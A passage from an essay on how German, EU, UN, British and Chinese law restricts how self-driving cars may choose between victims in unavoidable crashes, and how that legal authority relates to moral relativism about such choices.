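Germany has gone further and regulated the design itself. Section 1e of its Road Traffic Act, as amended in July 2021, requires a car with an autonomous driving function to have an accident-avoidance system designed to avoid and reduce harm. If the car can't avoid harming one legally protected interest or another, the system must weigh their importance and give human life the highest priority. A car should therefore hit a parked van rather than a pedestrian. If the only alternatives endanger human lives, the system may not weigh those lives by personal characteristics.

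So if C is Germany, neither the majority there nor an owner from B can have a car that spares the boy because he is young.

A 2022 decree added that when a car can protect its occupants only by endangering other people's lives, it must not give those people's protection lower priority. Lawyers call this the Mercedes rule because press reports had quoted a Mercedes manager as saying the company's cars would put their occupants first. The rule would seem to prohibit an ethical knob that gives the passenger more weight than a pedestrian.

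The act neither bans nor requires saving the larger number of people. The ethics commission whose report preceded it had rejected offsetting one life against another, but parliament left that prohibition out of the act. If a car has to hit either five people or one, the duty to reduce harm appears to favour hitting the one, but most German legal scholars read the constitution's guarantee of human dignity as forbidding anyone to trade one life for several. The legal scholar Iris Eisenberger reached a similar conclusion for Austria, relying partly on the right to life in the European Convention on Human Rights.

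Other lawyers disagree. They point out that the right to life requires states to take precautions against deadly risks, which may favour cars that kill fewer people. They also think the usual comparison with shooting down a hijacked plane is misleading, because shooting it down would almost certainly kill the passengers, while a car that swerves only changes several people's chances of being hit.

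Another gap concerns bystanders. The commission said that people who take part in creating a traffic risk must not sacrifice people who don't. The act has no such general rule, and the decree only forbids putting bystanders below the car's occupants. Suppose swerving onto the pavement would kill one person standing there but save two cyclists on the road. The decree doesn't settle this case, because none of the three is in the car.

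The act, like the commission's rules, probably allows a car to consider who has the signal, since that is a matter of conduct. A court could still decide that a car that kills people for crossing on red is punishing them, which is not the purpose of an accident-avoidance system.

### European approval rules

The EU regulation contains similar bans. When a car can't avoid risking one life or another, its system may not weigh people by personal characteristics or put the protection of people inside the car ahead of that of people outside. The regulation doesn't mention how many people are at risk. If a fault affects the brakes or steering, the car has to make its emergency stop with whatever performance remains. That rule doesn't settle whom to hit at the crossing, where nothing can stop the car in time.

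The regulation also says the car's strategy should take account of how vulnerable road users are. That is easy to apply to a cyclist and a lorry driver, because the lorry protects its driver. But age affects vulnerability too. Suppose a car must hit one of two people, and the impact would kill a 30-year-old with a probability of 0.1 and an 80-year-old with a probability of 0.3. A car that minimises expected deaths would hit the 30-year-old. Its manufacturer could say the choice was based only on vulnerability, but it would in effect be based on age. The regulation doesn't define the boundary between the two.

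In the EU, most fully automated vehicles can still be approved only in limited numbers. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) explains that since 2022 manufacturers have been able to register up to 1,500 vehicles of each type a year there. In March 2026 the Commission began to lift this cap, first for cars that park themselves, and added detailed tests for them. It left the bans on ranking victims unchanged.

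These bans limit what the society where the car operates can decide. In Croatia, for example, the rule that applies on the roads comes partly from the EU, so even if most Croatians favoured sparing the young, a car that did so couldn't be approved. EU countries can still regulate how automated vehicles circulate and operate in local transport. Croatia can therefore keep cars off a street or require an operator on board, but it can't demand a car that EU rules forbid.

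### The United Nations

In June 2026 a UN forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). There are two texts because countries belong to different treaties.

One is a draft UN regulation under a 1958 agreement, whose members recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members of it on 30 July and gave them six months to object. Unless more than a fifth object, it will count as adopted at the end of January 2027. Members can also decline to apply it.

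The other is a global technical regulation under a 1998 agreement whose parties include China and the United States. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, explains that under the draft, manufacturers would have to make a "safety case", a structured argument backed by evidence that the automated driving system (ADS) is free from unreasonable risk. The draft sets no numerical performance targets, but it requires that the system's driving not cause a collision, and that "when a collision cannot be avoided, the ADS shall aim to mitigate its severity".

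This requirement affects victims, since braking before hitting someone makes the crash less severe. But it doesn't rank the boy and the adult, because killing either is about equally severe. It also doesn't specify how to compare one death with three serious injuries. Manufacturers and national authorities would have to decide that, unless national law already does.

The treaty determines how much freedom countries keep. *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), from the US road safety agency NHTSA, says that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting some or all of the technical regulation. If a country decides it can't, it must explain why. According to Sidley, countries may also set stricter requirements, and the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its own rules.

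Under the 1958 agreement, by contrast, a country may have to accept a car that another country's authority has approved. GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reproduces the official record of a January meeting where Switzerland asked whether certain powers in the draft regulation also belonged to the authorities of countries that receive such cars. The British delegate replied that only the approving authority had them. If A and C both apply the regulation, A's officials could therefore do the main safety assessment of a car that will drive in C. The car would still have to obey C's traffic law, but C might have less opportunity to examine the car's accident rule.

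The UN texts allow for local differences in driving. Manufacturers have to show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Proposed guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would ask them to explain how they apply this standard and account for national differences. A firm might argue that a careful driver in Rome pulls out into smaller gaps than one in Oslo. That could change how much risk pedestrians bear without anyone asking Romans what they think is right.

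### Britain and China

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, which became law in May 2024, allows the government to authorise a self-driving car only if it can drive safely and legally without a human monitoring it. The act counts a car as driving legally if the risk of it committing a traffic offence is acceptably low. The act itself has no rule for choosing between victims.

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which officials will use to decide whether to authorise a vehicle, according to the consultation paper *Automated vehicles* (2026). The government published a draft on 17 June 2026. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* reports that the draft contains ten principles, that the consultation ran until 9 September, and that the main aim is for the cars to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.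 This sets a standard for how often cars should hurt people, but it gives engineers little help with the case of the boy and the adult, because two careful drivers with half a second to react could easily do different things.

Other parts of the British system were also unfinished. A separate call for evidence on vehicle approval, incident investigations and other matters closed in March, and the government hadn't responded when Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime* appeared.

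China is drafting its national regulation based on the UN technical regulation. At the January meeting, its delegate said the Chinese version would have additional, more detailed provisions to fit the national regulatory system. China had already presented a method for testing whether automated cars obey traffic rules. The method divides driving into 12 core tasks and uses 398 criteria, and cars have to pass in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it starts from the principle that an automated car should follow the same traffic rules as human drivers in the country where it operates.

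A test of this kind can show that a car stops at a red light, but not whom it would hit if it couldn't stop. China's science ministry also published ethical guidelines for research on driving automation in July 2025. They are advice to developers, so they can't keep a car off the road as the EU's approval rules can.

On this evidence, Chinese and European regulators agree that the car should follow local traffic law. A Chinese firm in Zagreb therefore can't defend breaking Croatian traffic law by saying that its car obeyed Chinese rules. But this agreement doesn't resolve the harder disagreement about victims, except in places such as the EU that have specific bans.

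### What companies change

Companies' accounts of entering a new country are mostly about traffic. When the American robotaxi firm Waymo began work in Tokyo in 2025, drivers from the taxi company Nihon Kotsu first drove its cars manually to map the streets. Waymo presented driving on the left and coping with dense traffic as the main things its system would have to learn. It planned to start in London the same way, with trained people at the wheel. Verne's account of its preparations in Zagreb is similar.

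None of these changes affects how much weight the car gives to anyone's life.

Some traffic rules contain moral priorities. Arizona requires drivers to leave at least three feet, or about 90 centimetres, when they overtake a cyclist, and Germany requires 1.5 metres in towns. A robotaxi that moved from Phoenix to Munich would have to leave more room and sometimes wait behind a cyclist it could have passed in Phoenix. Its passengers would lose a little time to make the cyclist safer. Complying with the German rule therefore also means adopting German lawmakers' judgement about how to share risk.

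The manufacturer can still exceed the legal minimum by making its cars leave cyclists two metres instead of 1.5. It would be adapting to local moral priorities if it did this because people in Munich think cyclists deserve more protection. But it might choose the same distance because Munich's cyclists wobble more on cobbles, and then it would be applying the priorities it uses elsewhere to different facts.

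To find out which had happened, a regulator would have to ask why the firm changed the setting. It could start with the EU's application form, which requires manufacturers to describe how their system is specified to behave in emergencies. Comparing the forms for two countries might show that a car gives different weights to the same people. The firm's reasons, if anyone wrote them down, would probably be in its internal records.

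Neither Waymo's announcements nor Verne's account describes changing how a car ranks possible victims. This is weak evidence that the companies don't make such changes, because they have little reason to advertise them. But the adaptation they do describe isn't evidence that relativistic cars already exist.

### How much is left to the engineers

Pölzler accepts that traffic law determines the overwhelming majority of a car's decisions, but he argues that the law will always leave many others open because traffic situations vary so much. In 2021 he gave the example of Phoenix, where driverless cars had been carrying passengers for more than a year although no law determined whether a car forced to choose ought to kill a boy or an adult.

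European law has since closed part of this gap. The table applies the German and EU rules to several possible accident rules.

| Accident rule | Position under the German and EU rules |
|---|---|
| Spare the younger person | Forbidden |
| Protect passengers ahead of people outside | Forbidden |
| Spare the person who has the signal | Not mentioned, probably allowed |
| Save the larger group | Not mentioned, disputed in Germany |
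| Brake in lane whoever is there | Allowed if it doesn't neglect a safer manoeuvre |

At the crossing, these rules still don't require the car to hold its course. A manufacturer could even let it choose at random, because a random choice doesn't weigh anyone by personal characteristics. The boy would then have a 50% chance of surviving, but he would die if the car followed the signal or always stayed in its lane.

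Pölzler's claim still seems right, though the law now excludes some of the answers he wanted to leave to local opinion. His relativistic car would have to weigh age differently in different countries, but in the EU it can't legally give age any weight in such a crash.

Even without a statute, a court would have to decide the case if the visitor's family sued, perhaps by asking whether a reasonable manufacturer would have designed the car to swerve. Later manufacturers could follow the judgment, which should narrow the gap over time. But the engineers who write the first accident rule have no such judgment to consult, and a court may never reach the question if the family wins on a claim about the brakes.

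The law leaves even more room for choice in everyday driving. Suppose it requires cars to leave at least 1.5 metres when overtaking a cyclist and sets a speed limit of 50 km/h. A firm can still choose among many combinations of distance and speed, each with a slightly different risk to the cyclist and journey time for the passenger. A legislature could tighten the limits, but it couldn't sensibly prescribe every movement of a car. General duties to drive carefully rule out the reckless combinations, and engineers choose among the rest.

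### Why legal authority doesn't prove the majority right

When a rule does apply, it binds the firm in A whatever its engineers believe. But whether a rule has authority is a separate question from whether it is right, as Himmelreich points out, so C's morality could still be mistaken. People usually recognise this difference in their own country, where they pay taxes they think unfair and campaign against laws they obey.

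Germany's ban on ranking people by age, which took effect in July 2021, shows why legal authority should be distinguished from moral truth. If legal authority settled moral truth, ranking people by age on German roads might have been morally fine that June and wrong in August, only because the law had changed. The members of parliament who supported the ban presumably thought that ranking people was already wrong, or they would have had less reason to forbid it.

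A relativist of the kind Pölzler describes shouldn't equate a place's law with its moral standards either. If 60% of Croatians think a car should spare the young, a car that ignores age does the wrong thing by their society's standards, even though EU law requires it to ignore age. A relativist who wanted to defend the law would need another reason, such as the value of one rule for the whole EU or Croatia's agreement to be bound by EU law.

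Universalists can disagree with the law too. One who thinks children should come first will consider the EU's ban a mistake, and citing the law won't show that she is wrong.

The ban can still give Pony.ai a good moral reason to leave age out of its accident rule in Zagreb. Other road users can rely on a public rule, and a foreign company that broke it in secret would be putting its own judgement above that of the institutions entitled to decide. So a Croatian who thinks the ban is wrong could still want the company to obey it while she tries to change it.
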